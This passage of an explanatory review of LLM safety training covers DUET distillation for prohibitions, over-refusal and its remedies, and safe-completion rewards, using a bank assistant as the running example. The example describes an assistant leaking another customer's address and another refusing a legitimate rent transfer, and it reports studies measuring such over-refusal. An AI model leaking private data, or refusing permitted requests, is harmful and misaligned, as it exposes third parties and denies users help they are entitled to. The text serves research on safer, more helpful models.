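where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. A difference in size or skill between two models can't affect this score, because there is only one model. DUET keeps the 10 per cent of tokens with the highest scores and ignores the rest when it teaches the student to follow the rule.

For the bank, the rule would be the ban on disclosing other clients' data. Both copies would receive the rest of the policy. The probabilities below are invented.

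| Next token in the leaking reply | p⁺ (sees the rule) | p⁻ (doesn't see it) | Excess of p⁻ over p⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Of" (course) | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| "14" | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| "Mill" | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| "Lane" | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| "today" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

DUET would select "14" and "Of" but not "Mill" or "Lane". "Of course" is harmless in itself, but the reply starts to comply there, so the rule makes a large difference at that point. The street name is part of the leak, yet once the house number has appeared, even the teacher, the copy that sees the rule, predicts the rest of the address. If the student imitated the teacher at every token, it would learn to finish the address. Li, Li and Que discard such tokens because the student's earlier mistake has corrupted the teacher's predictions.

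### Pull, push, purify and preserve

The training loss has four terms. Leaving out their weights, it is

L = L_pos + L_neg + L_syn + L_util.

The first term, L_pos, pulls the student's probabilities towards p⁺. The second, L_neg, pushes the student away from tokens that the teacher favours more when it can't see the rule. The size of this excess is

(p⁻_t(v) − p⁺_t(v))₊,

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. In the table, "14" has an excess of 0.70, so the push against it is strong, while "today" has none.

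Even the copy that sees the rule gives "14" a 20 per cent chance, and a student that matched it perfectly would still leak quite often. The third term, L_syn, therefore sets a purified target in a second phase of training, once the student has stabilized. The target lies beyond p⁺, in the direction away from p⁻. A standard way to write such an extrapolation is

p*(v) ∝ p⁺(v) × (p⁺(v)/p⁻(v))^γ,

where γ sets how far to go. Suppose the only alternative to "14" is "private", with a probability of 0.80 when the teacher sees the rule and 0.10 when it doesn't. With γ = 1, the target probability of "14" falls from 20 per cent to 0.7 per cent.

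These three terms teach the student to obey the prohibition. The fourth, L_util, trains it to match the teacher's probabilities for the most likely next tokens on legitimate queries. The bank would use this term for the caller's request to block her card, ideally with the earlier address request still in the trajectory.

### What DUET achieved

Li, Li and Que built a benchmark with five families of business tasks. Its induction queries try to draw out a violation, its boundary queries come close to what is forbidden, and its normal queries are legitimate. The prohibitions include company policies and limits on personal data and tools. The training set has about 2,500 examples, roughly a quarter of them normal.

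The evaluation set has 600 induction and boundary queries and 100 normal ones. For 200 of the 600, the prohibitions come from a pool not used in training, so the model can't succeed on them by memorizing rules. A judge model checks replies to the induction and boundary queries for violations, and replies to the normal queries for refusal, evasion or irrelevance.

In the table below, plain distillation means imitating a single teacher at every token. The reminder is a short text at the start of the teacher's reply that prompts the teacher to think about the rule.

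| Model | Complied with the prohibition | Answered legitimate queries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B teacher | 43.8% | 95% |
| Same teacher with a reminder | 59.3% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B before training | 41.5% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, plain distillation | 54.8% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, DUET | 72.3% | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B teacher | 64.5% | 86% |
| Same teacher with a reminder | 80.2% | 46% |
| Qwen3-1.7B before training | 46.8% | 86% |
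| Qwen3-1.7B, plain distillation | 81.0% | 88% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DUET | 83.8% | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B, DUET with itself as teacher | 85.2% | 91% |

DUET made the 1.5B model much more compliant and also more helpful. It did far better than the reminder, which made the Qwen3 teacher fail more than half of the legitimate queries. The reminder still raised the teacher's combined benchmark score from 67.6 to 75.3, because that score gives the 600 restricted queries six times the weight of the 100 legitimate ones. A bank that added a stern sentence to its assistant's instructions to stop leaks might also make the assistant fail legitimate queries, and it would need a separate helpfulness score to notice.

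Compliance was uneven even after training. Across the five task families, the 1.5B model's combined score ranged from 52.9 to 95.7 per cent.

### How much of the gain belongs to DUET?

The helpfulness results come from only 100 queries. If a model answers 93 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 86 to 97 per cent. On Qwen2.5, DUET answers two more queries than plain distillation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

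The boundary queries can't fill this gap. A cautious model is most likely to refuse too much on these queries, but the judge checks only whether the reply breaks the rule, so a refusal always passes.

Much of the rise from 79 to 93 per cent may also come from learning from a larger model. The 7B teacher answered 95 per cent of legitimate queries, and plain distillation from it brought the student to 91 per cent, which accounts for 12 of the 14 points. The 8B model is a cleaner test because it served as its own teacher and had no stronger model to learn from. Its compliance rose by about 21 points, while the share of legitimate queries it answered rose from 86 to 91 per cent. This is good evidence that DUET can improve compliance without much loss of helpfulness, but it is unclear whether it also improves helpfulness.

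The advantage over plain distillation also depends heavily on the model. It is about 17 points of compliance on Qwen2.5 but under 3 on Qwen3-1.7B. Li, Li and Que attribute the smaller gain to the Qwen3 teacher already following rules well, which leaves fewer bad signals to remove, and to the teacher and student sharing a vocabulary. That is plausible, but it means a developer with a capable teacher may get most of the benefit from plain distillation.

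Li, Li and Que argue that supervised fine-tuning and DPO are structurally unsuited to this task, but they tested neither. The closest method they tested is AlignDistil, which distils from a target built from two preference-trained models. It reached only 43.5 per cent compliance on Qwen2.5. They attribute this to its whole-reply labels, but one poor result for a hybrid method is weak evidence of how well DPO would do with carefully built preference pairs.

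### Why correcting a few words still affects other replies

Li, Li and Que also removed parts of DUET one at a time and retrained the 1.5B model.

| Version | Complied with the prohibition | Answered legitimate queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.3% | 93% |
| Teacher writes the training replies | 58.3% | 90% |
| One teacher, which sees the rule | 58.8% | 89% |
| All tokens instead of the top 10% | 66.0% | 88% |
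| No pull | 66.2% | 90% |
| No push | 67.0% | 89% |
| No purified target | 63.7% | 90% |
| No preservation term | 73.0% | 62% |

Selecting tokens raises compliance by about six points. It does much less for helpfulness, since a model trained on all tokens still answered 88 per cent of the legitimate queries. The preservation term matters far more for helpfulness. Without it, the model answered only 62 per cent, down from 79 per cent before any training.

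Without the preservation term, the model became much worse at answering legitimate queries, even though it learned from only a tenth of the tokens. Choosing tokens controls which errors the model learns from, but the updates still change weights that also handle legitimate requests. The preservation term counters this directly, and it lowered compliance by less than one point.

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove specific knowledge from a model, has had similar results. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) also used disagreement between two helper models to choose tokens. For example, one helper was trained on all the data and the other only on what the main model should keep. On a set of news articles, the original model scored 0.55 for the knowledge it was supposed to retain. Unlearning every token of the unwanted articles reduced this to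 zero. Training on the retained articles at the same time raised it to 0.17, and selecting tokens as well raised it only to about 0.20. On a second data set, selection preserved more of the retained material but less knowledge of real authors.

Even if it corrects single tokens, then, the bank should put its effort into legitimate examples first.

### Does disagreement point to the right words?

DUET assumes that the tokens on which the two copies disagree most are the ones that matter for the rule. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks this assumption by comparing reasoning models with copies of themselves instructed to refuse harmful requests. About 8 per cent of tokens accounted for 80 per cent of the disagreement, which supports training on a small selection of tokens.

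However, 71 per cent of those high-disagreement tokens were unrelated to safety. Some were punctuation or words like "the", some were changes of wording, and for others both versions favoured the same word with different confidence. An instruction to refuse evidently changes how a model writes as well as what it will say. Comparing two copies of one teacher isolates the effect of the rule, as Li, Li and Que intend, but that effect can include a change of style. DUET's top 10 per cent may therefore contain many tokens that have nothing to do with the rule.

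Liu and colleagues filter these out with word lists that a judge model prepares in advance. They keep three kinds of change: from compliance towards refusal ("The" becomes "But"), towards checking for risk ("make" becomes "check"), and to explicit words such as "illegal". Training then uses only about 2 per cent of the tokens. A bank would need its own lists, because its assistant should decline the address request without calling the caller's question dangerous or illegal.

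They also confirm that the teacher's advice gets worse when the student's reply starts badly. The longer the student's unsafe reply runs, the less often the teacher can steer it back to safety. They therefore cut the student's replies short at first and allow longer ones as training makes the student safer.

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) restricts training differently, by choosing 50 tokens typical of refusals and changing only how likely the student is to use them. Training on 100 harmful requests cut the average attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 4.59 to 1.48 per cent and left the model's general ability almost unchanged. On Llama-3-8B the rate barely moved, from 3.75 to 3.54 per cent. The teacher refuses harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, and the main tests don't count refusals of harmless requests, so the method's effect on a card request is unknown.

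Even a relevant token can be hard to learn from. In experiments on mathematics, *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that the teacher's corrections helped most when they favoured tokens that were already plausible to the student. Training on just 5 per cent of tokens, selected on this basis, often matched or beat training on all of them. If the bank's assistant gives "private" almost no probability after "Her address is", a large disagreement with the teacher at that point may teach it little.

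The difficulty is greater when the student never produces the right behaviour. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, trained models on mathematics problems they had failed in all 128 attempts. Learning from the teacher's comments on their own attempts brought almost no improvement, whereas learning from solutions the teacher wrote helped substantially. In DUET, by contrast, compliance fell from 72.3 to 58.3 per cent when the teacher wrote the replies, probably because the student already complied 41.5 per cent of the time and so had plenty of good behaviour to build on.

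Hao and colleagues combine the two approaches. They find the passage where the student's attempt goes wrong and have the teacher rewrite only that passage, starting from the student's own text. The student then trains on the rewrite. This beat the strongest alternative by 5.60 per cent on a simulated shopping task. Nobody has shown that it works for prohibitions, but it would suit an assistant that leaks addresses almost every time someone asks.

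### Using the method at the bank

The bank's policy already banned the disclosure when the assistant leaked the address, so if the bank uses the same model as the teacher, the copy that sees the rule may leak it too. That copy might give "14" a probability of 0.85, compared with 0.90 for the copy that doesn't see the rule. The disagreement would then be small, and DUET could skip the token that needs correcting, a problem that the DUET benchmark partly hides.

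A larger teacher would help, as would a reminder that makes the rule harder to overlook. But the Qwen3 results show that a teacher with a reminder may refuse a great deal, and the student shouldn't learn how to reply to legitimate requests from such a teacher. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) deals with this by instructing the teacher to refuse when a request is harmful, and not to refuse or add safety disclaimers when it is benign. Someone has to sort the requests first, which the bank can do when it labels each turn of a flagged conversation.

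What a model learns from DUET also carries over only modestly to other instructions. On SysBench, which tests how well models follow an operator's instructions on matters such as content, style and role, the 1.5B model met 30.4 per cent of the criteria before training, 33.2 per cent after plain distillation and 34.4 per cent after DUET. The 7B teacher with its reminder met 62.5 per cent. Training a small model on a few prohibitions is therefore unlikely to make it reliable on the rest of a bank's long policy.

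The assistant's first mistake was to look up the other customer's record. A tool call is also a string of tokens, so the two copies of the teacher could differ on the name of the lookup function just as they do on a house number. In principle, DUET could therefore correct the lookup before any address reaches the conversation. But the benchmark gives its judge only a query, a reply and a prohibition, so the bank would have to test for itself whether the trained assistant stops looking up other customers' records and still calls the function that blocks the card.

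## Why do corrected models refuse harmless requests, and what reduces it?

After the bank has retrained its assistant on flagged conversations, a new caller passes the identity check and asks the assistant to send her rent to another person's account. It replies that it can't discuss other people's accounts. None of the flagged conversations included an ordinary transfer like the one she wanted.

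The main explanation is that training tied refusals to the wrong feature of the flagged requests. In those requests, callers asked for the address on another person's account, and the corrected reply was always a refusal, because the callers had no right to the data. But a model can fit these examples equally well by refusing whenever the words "another person's account" appear. Training won't correct this unless some examples pair those words with a helpful reply.

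### Harmless words that trigger refusals

Xue and colleagues call such harmless cues refusal triggers. They extracted these triggers by having GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to remove the harm but keep the harmless events. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one legally and retrieve them. If GPT-4o refused to answer the rewritten request, they repeated the extraction.

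They then made three versions of each trigger. Level 1 changed only the wording, level 2 could drop one element, and level 3 could drop any number of them. The table shows how often an "uncensored" Llama 3 8B, a version modified to refuse very little, refused these harmless requests before and after supervised fine-tuning. A higher α gives refusals more weight in training.

| Harmless request | Before training | α = 0.2 | Refusals only (α = 1) |
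|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

Training clearly caused the refusals, because the same model had answered nearly all of these requests beforehand. The decline from 71.4 to 45.4 per cent also fits the explanation, although level 3 requests are vaguer as well as less similar to the originals. The last column is weak evidence about triggers, because a model trained only on refusals refused almost everything.

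Xue and colleagues also compared hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for a token, in a Llama 2 model trained only on refusals. Chat requests that the model refused had hidden states closer to those of the triggers than requests it answered did. This correlation does not show that resembling the triggers causes refusal. The comparison used the last token of each request in the model's later layers, where the hidden state already reflects the coming reply. The model refused about 95 per cent of the triggers, so a refused request may resemble them because the model is about to refuse both.

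### Harmless examples that match the triggers

If harmless cues cause the refusals, the obvious remedy is to train the model to answer requests that contain those cues. Xue and colleagues paired the cues with helpful answers and used these 248 examples in place of about 22,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. They tested the trained models on ordinary chat requests (Koala), the hard subset of OR-Bench, and harmful requests (Sorry-Bench), using phrase matching to detect refusals.

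| Training of the uncensored Llama 3 | Koala refused | OR-Bench hard refused | Sorry-Bench not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| SFT, general examples | 57.2% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| SFT, matched examples | 21.1% | 59.2% | 8.0% |
| RL, general examples | 6.7% | 98.5% | 8.2% |
| RL, matched examples | 4.4% | 57.1% | 25.3% |

Matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal but also weakened safety. With reinforcement learning, the share of harmful requests that got past the model tripled. On the hard prompts, both corrected models still refused far more often than the starting model.

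The improvement may be smaller in practice, because the model trained on general examples refused unusually often, including 96 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on a similar mixture of Alpaca instructions and refusals, and their model still answered 79 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the match itself matters. When Xue and colleagues built the harmless examples from level 2 rewordings, which may drop just one element, refusals of Koala requests rose from 21.1 to 54.6 per cent, almost as high as with general examples. The share of harmful requests not refused fell from 8.0 to 3.5 per cent, so the looser examples made the model more cautious with both kinds of request.

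For the bank, a close match would be a request to transfer rent to another person's account, in the same format as the flagged conversations. Training on good turns kept from those conversations, or on sensitive but benign turns like those in TRACE, would help the caller pay the rent only if some of those turns included a transfer.

### Stock refusals and reasons

The corrected replies can also encourage the shortcut. Most refusals in safety data open with a stock phrase ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and then give a reason. Kim and Kim (2026) separated the two in *Refuse without Refusal*. They trained four base models with no earlier safety training on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the replies to the harmful requests.

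A refusal still withholds the harmful information when the stock phrase is removed and only the reasons remain. When asked how to blow up a house, a model trained only on the reasons answered that this is illegal and dangerous. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it gave instructions, while the model trained on both the stock phrase and the reasons apologized and talked about the risk of harm.

The next table shows the share of XSTest's safe prompts that two of the models answered and the share of harmful requests they complied with in MaliciousInstruct, another test set.

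| Safety replies in training | Llama 3.1 8B: safe answered | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful complied | Mistral 7B: safe answered | Mistral 7B: harmful complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reason | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Reason, then stock phrase | 60% | 4% | 60% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Reason that names the request | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

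Removing the stock phrase greatly reduced over-refusal but may have made the models slightly less safe. When GPT-5.1 replaced a Llama model as the judge, Llama trained on reasons alone complied with 2 per cent of harmful requests, and Mistral complied with none. On four sets of harmful prompts that included jailbreaks, models trained on reasons alone were about as safe as those trained on both the reasons and the stock phrase.

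Kim and Kim cut the reasons to one sentence, about as long as a stock refusal. Models trained on these short reasons still answered many more harmless prompts than models trained on stock refusals, so length doesn't explain the difference.

The most direct test of the shortcut used five risky words. For each word, Kim and Kim took the 256 replies that gave only reasons and added the stock phrase to the about 51 whose requests contained that word. They then asked 50 harmless questions containing the word.

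| Word in the harmless question | Answered: no stock phrases | Answered: stock phrase tied to this word | Answered: stock phrase tied to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

For each of the five words, the model answered the fewest questions when the stock phrase was tied to that word. The experiment changed only where the phrase appeared, so it shows that stock refusals can attach to individual words. But some of the effects are small. Answers to "money" questions fell to 42 per cent whichever other word the phrase was tied to, so tying it to "money" accounts for only six points of the drop, or three questions.

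A fixed opening can cause these refusals even when it isn't an apology. When Kim and Kim also put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason in the safety data, Llama answered only 44 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts, nearly as few as with the stock refusal. Using 15 different refusal phrases instead of one raised the figure from 39 to 55 per cent. The model seems to need to learn only when to produce a fixed opening, and a risky word is often a good enough signal. The rest of the reply then follows from the opening. To give a reason specific to the request, the model has to take in more of what the user asked.

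Another test supports this reading. Kim and Kim blanked out each token of a prompt in turn and measured how much the model's uncertainty about the first word of its response changed. They inspected the results for 79 safe XSTest prompts by hand. The words that most affected this uncertainty merely sounded risky in 48 prompts for the model trained on both parts, while they were relevant to the prompt's meaning in 78 for the model trained on reasons alone.

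The bank should therefore avoid writing the same polite refusal into every corrected conversation. It could train the assistant to explain that the address belongs to another customer and that only that customer may hear it, before declining. Putting the refusal last keeps part of the benefit and still gives the caller a clear answer.

### Why correct labels may not be enough

A model can still refuse some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, even when every such request in its training data has a helpful answer. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) trace this to the gradients, the directions in which training examples push the model's weights.

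For a harmless request x, they define the model's preference for refusing as

m(x) = log π(refusal | x) − log π(helpful answer | x).

A small training step of size η on harmful requests changes this preference by approximately

Δm ≈ η (g_refusal − g_helpful) · g_harmful.

Here g_harmful is the average gradient of the harmful examples, and the other two are the gradients x would produce if its label were a refusal or a helpful answer. The dot product is large when two gradients point the same way. An example that teaches the model to withhold addresses therefore makes it more likely to refuse the rent transfer if the example's gradient has a larger dot product with the gradient for refusing the transfer than with the gradient for making it.

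Harmful examples also reinforce one another because their gradients point in similar directions. In Llama 2 7B, ten directions accounted for 78 per cent of the gradient energy (the sum of squared gradient lengths) of harmful requests paired with refusals. The figure was 29 per cent for ordinary requests with helpful answers, whose gradients are more scattered, and 57 per cent for ordinary requests paired with the same refusals. Repetitive refusals thus account for much of the concentration, which fits what Kim and Kim found, but not all of it.

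On three models, a condition that guarantees a pull towards refusal held for 70 to 84 per cent of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The formula was much worse at predicting the strength of the pull, with a rank correlation of only 0.24 to 0.37 between its predictions and the changes measured after an actual training step. The match should be nearly exact for a small enough step, so the formula misses most of the variation between prompts at the learning rates used in training. Chen and colleagues don't claim that this mechanism is the only cause of over-refusal.

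They also tested it by changing the training. Their method, GOAL, finds the ten main directions of the harmful gradients. Whenever the model trains on a harmless look-alike, GOAL removes the part of that example's gradient g that lies along them:

g_new = g − Pg,

where P projects a gradient onto those ten directions. It may seem odd to discard part of a helpful lesson. But for roughly three quarters of the look-alikes they checked, the discarded part would have raised the probability of a refusal proportionally more than that of the helpful answer.

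With this change alone, Llama 2 7B answered 72.0 per cent of the hard OR-Bench prompts, up from 66.0 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Removing ten random directions instead lowered the figure to 59.7 per cent, and removing the main directions of ordinary examples lowered it to 51.2 per cent. The gain therefore depends on removing the harmful directions specifically, at least in this model. The full method also trains the model to separate its hidden states for harmful requests from those for harmless ones.

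A simpler way to reduce these refusals is to give harmful examples less weight, but this makes unsafe replies much more common. Halving their weight raised the share of harmless prompts answered on OKTest, another over-refusal test, from 92.3 to 96.7 per cent, but it also raised the share of unsafe replies to 516 harmful prompts from 2.1 to 12.2 per cent. Changing the overall share of safety data involves a similar trade-off.

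### Separating requests inside the model

Lu and colleagues explain over-refusal in a related way. When a model learns to refuse a harmful request x, the probability that it refuses another request x′ changes roughly in proportion to K(x′, x), which measures how similarly changes in the weights affect the model's predictions for the two requests. They found that K was high between harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, and that ordinary safety training barely changed K. This evidence is correlational and comes from 25 prompts of each kind.

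Chen and colleagues found that hidden states from the middle of the network best distinguish harmful requests from harmless look-alikes. In Llama 2 7B, a simple classifier using layer 13 ranked a random harmful prompt above a random look-alike 86 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent at layer 29, near the end, and 50 per cent by chance. The model seems to partly lose useful information about the difference in its later layers, though this measurement alone can't show that the loss causes refusals.

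Lu and colleagues' remedy, DCR, adds a stage before safety training. This stage uses 250 safe XSTest prompts and 500 harmful ones to train a middle layer to produce similar hidden states for prompts of the same kind and dissimilar ones for prompts of different kinds. The later layers stay fixed. Ordinary safety training then uses 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals.

The table compares DCR with ordinary safety training and with a version that adds the same XSTest prompts to the ordinary training data. The test prompts are from OR-Bench, which DCR didn't train on.

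| Training | Llama 3 8B: harmless answered | Llama 3 8B: safe replies | Qwen2.5-7B: harmless answered | Qwen2.5-7B: safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 59% | 93% | 34% | 95% |
| With look-alikes added | 59% | 91% | 53% | 95% |
| With DCR first | 85% | 91% | 71% | 94% |

DCR reduced safety by at most two points here, but Llama's score on OpenBookQA, a science test, fell from 45 to 39 per cent, and GPT-4o-mini rated the DCR model's replies better than the ordinary model's only about 46 per cent of the time. DCR lowered K between harmful requests and look-alikes and also reduced over-refusal, which is interventional evidence for the explanation. However, DCR changed the model in other ways too, so this result doesn't isolate K as the cause.

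ACTOR also works on hidden states, but it starts with a model that has already had safety training. Chen and colleagues describe how it trains a single layer to suppress the activation components that trigger refusals. In the rent transfer example, the layer would pass on less of the signal that leads to "I can't discuss other people's accounts". Lu and colleagues object that such methods assume the model's activations clearly separate harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. If they don't, suppressing the refusal signal for harmless requests can also weaken it for harmful ones.

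### Teaching the model to reason about both meanings

In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the training replies themselves to teach models the difference between harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. They had one language model write prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, and another judge whether the prompts were harmless. They kept a prompt only if at least one of several test models refused it and a final check confirmed it was harmless. This gave about 15,000 training prompts in 44 categories.

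Each reply identifies the safe and unsafe meanings of the request, answers the safe one in detail, explains the risks of the unsafe one, and ends with a summary and a caution. A version for reasoning models adds a long chain of thought before the reply.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 from FalseReject. Adding the FalseReject examples raised the model's score on the hard OR-Bench prompts from 44.6 to 64.7 per cent and on FalseReject's own test from 57.4 to 98.8 per cent. Scores on four sets of harmful prompts stayed the same or rose slightly. The much larger gain on FalseReject's own test suggests that part of what the model learned is specific to that kind of prompt.

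FalseReject's reasoning examples mainly improved safety for models trained on general reasoning data. Without them, Llama 3 8B scored 98.3 per cent on the hard OR-Bench prompts but only 17.1 per cent on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. With them, it scored 100 per cent on both.

A model could earn those perfect scores without fully answering every harmless request, because the measure counts a safe partial answer as a success for harmful and harmless prompts alike. A model that gave cautious partial answers to everything would score 100 per cent on both. Such answers are a form of safe completion and, like TRACE's CAUTION replies, they can give a caller information but don't complete a task such as paying her rent.

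### The remedies on the same models and tests

The scores above aren't comparable across remedies because the studies used different models, judges and measures. Chen and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuning, DCR, ACTOR and GOAL on the same models. All four methods used the same 500 training examples (200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary requests and 100 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones), except in DCR's extra stage. The table shows the share of OKTest's 300 harmless prompts that were answered and the share of the 516 harmful prompts that received safe replies. None of the methods used OKTest for training.

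| Training | Gemma 7B: answered | Gemma 7B: safe | Llama 2 7B: answered | Llama 2 7B: safe | Qwen3-8B: answered | Qwen3-8B: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 97.5% | 76.0% | 99.8% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.7% | 97.7% | 92.3% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 99.6% |
| DCR | 80.3% | 95.4% | 92.0% | 96.5% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| ACTOR | 78.0% | 95.9% | 93.3% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
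| GOAL | 87.3% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.5% |

GOAL did best on harmless prompts and lost little safety, but its designers ran the comparison. DCR may have been at a disadvantage, because Lu and colleagues designed it to be used before safety training and the tested models had already been safety-trained. The comparison is more relevant to a bank for that reason, since a bank would normally start from a safety-trained model too.

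On Llama 2, ordinary fine-tuning with 100 look-alikes achieved most of the available gain and did about as well as DCR and ACTOR. This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' result, in which adding look-alikes to the training data did not improve Llama 3's results on OR-Bench. The difference may be due to proportion, since look-alikes made up a fifth of Chen and colleagues' examples but only about 1 per cent of Lu and colleagues'. Qwen3-8B, the newest of the models, had little over-refusal left to remove, and GOAL beat ordinary fine-tuning on it by seven prompts.

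Reducing refusals also doesn't produce an equal gain in useful answers. Three people rated replies from Llama 2 7B to 200 harmless prompts. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, ACTOR produced 13 fewer refusals or evasions but only seven more answers that were helpful and correct, while GOAL produced 23 fewer refusals and 19 more such answers.

None of the five studies tested its remedy in a conversation with a task to finish. Their over-refusal tests score text replies to single prompts, so they don't measure the effect of an earlier suspicious request or whether an assistant, once it stops refusing transfers, sends the right amount to the right account. The bank could start with the simplest remedy, ordinary fine-tuning with enough closely matched requests and varied refusals. It could then check completed transfers and leaked addresses separately before trying anything that alters the model's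 gradients or hidden states.

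## What can a model be trained to do instead of refusing?

Better training examples can stop an assistant from refusing a rent transfer, but it should never be trained to read out a stranger's address. An assistant will therefore always leave some requests partly or wholly unmet, and the caller's chance of getting help then depends on what it does instead of just refusing.

### Changing the subject

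In 2020, researchers at Facebook built chatbots that changed the subject when a conversation became unsafe. These were open-domain chatbots, which chat about anything and have no task to finish. A classifier checked the user's message and the bot's planned reply, and if it flagged either, the bot suggested another topic. The researchers also trained a model to change the subject on its own, by replacing the replies in flagged training examples with suggestions of another topic.

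Changing the subject does little harm in small talk, where one topic is about as good as another, but people call a bank for a reason. If a caller asks for another customer's address and the assistant offers to talk about savings rates, she doesn't learn that the address is off limits and may well ask again. If she then reports her lost card and the earlier request still triggers the change of subject, the assistant brings up savings rates again and her card stays active.

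### Replies that keep to the task

A partial answer gives as much as the rules allow. If a customer asks how thieves copy cards, the assistant can explain that they attach hidden readers to cash machines and describe how to spot one, without explaining how to build one. TRACE's CAUTION action rewards such replies. Partial answers don't suit personal data, because naming only the street still discloses part of the address.

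The assistant can offer a safe substitute, which serves the purpose behind the request in another way. For example, a caller may want a neighbour's address because she received the neighbour's bank letter by mistake. The assistant can't give her the address, but it can explain how to return the letter to the bank.

A clarifying question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the assistant does. If a caller asks "What address do you have for Mrs Shah?", the assistant can check the caller's own record to see whether she is Mrs Shah, in which case the request is harmless. If she wants a stranger's address, asking why is pointless because no reason would entitle her to it. But if she reports a lost card and has two, the assistant must ask which one she lost.

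Transferring the caller to a person suits requests that the assistant can't safely judge, such as a PIN change for a caller who has just tried to get someone else's address. The caller may have to wait in a queue, so the assistant should block her card before it transfers her. The developer also has to penalize unnecessary transfers in training, because otherwise the model can avoid every mistake by transferring everyone.

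### OpenAI's safe-completion training

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between full answers, limited answers and refusals that offer an alternative. OpenAI had trained its earlier model o3 either to comply or to refuse.

Training starts with a supervised stage. Each prompt belongs to a safety category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, and each category has a written policy. The developers add the policy to the prompt and tell a reasoning model to consult it and then pick one of three kinds of reply:

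- a direct answer, if the request is harmless;
- a safe completion, meaning general guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the content but doesn't ban it;
- a refusal with a brief reason and constructive alternatives, if the model can't safely fulfil any part of the request.

A judge model discards unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the prompt and train the model to reproduce the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to apply the policy even when the prompt doesn't include it. In one example, a user asks whether he can pay for gum and walk out with earbuds in his bag. The training reply declines to advise him, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for a pair.

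Reinforcement learning follows. One reward model scores the reply's safety, s, and another its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s.

A reply that commits a serious violation has s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A reply can get a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by giving clear reasons for declining and offering useful alternatives.

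The example below applies the formula, with invented scores, to a caller who asks in one message for a card block and another customer's address.

| Reply | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything without explanation | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Refuses everything, gives reasons and a phone number | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Blocks the card, explains why the address is private | 0.9 | 1 | **0.90** |
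| Blocks the card, names only the street | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Blocks the card, reads out the address | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Because s can't exceed 1, a model can't get extra reward for added harmlessness by refusing everything, though it can when the reward subtracts a penalty for harm.

The developer still sets the balance by choosing how to scale the safety score. Suppose the caller asks only for the address. A well-explained refusal might score 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while naming the street scores 0.8 and 0.7. The rewards, helpfulness times safety, are 0.50 and 0.56, so training favours the partial leak. In general, a less safe reply earns a higher reward whenever it raises helpfulness by a larger factor than it lowers safety. Gradual safety scores make sense for advice that becomes more dangerous with more detail, but for customer data, the bank should give any disclosure a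 safety score of zero.

Both reward models read only the prompt and the final reply, so a bank would have to check tool calls separately, as with TRACE.

### Why judge the reply and not the user?

Yuan and colleagues object to refusal training because it makes the model guess the user's intent. They asked o3 twice for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. When the request read like an engineering exercise, o3 answered in full, with calculations and a list of components. When the wording was slightly more suspicious, it refused in one line. At least one of those replies must be wrong, since the requested information is equally dangerous in both cases.

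GPT-5 declined to give the figures even for the more innocent version. It pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draw up a checklist for suppliers or a circuit template without numbers.

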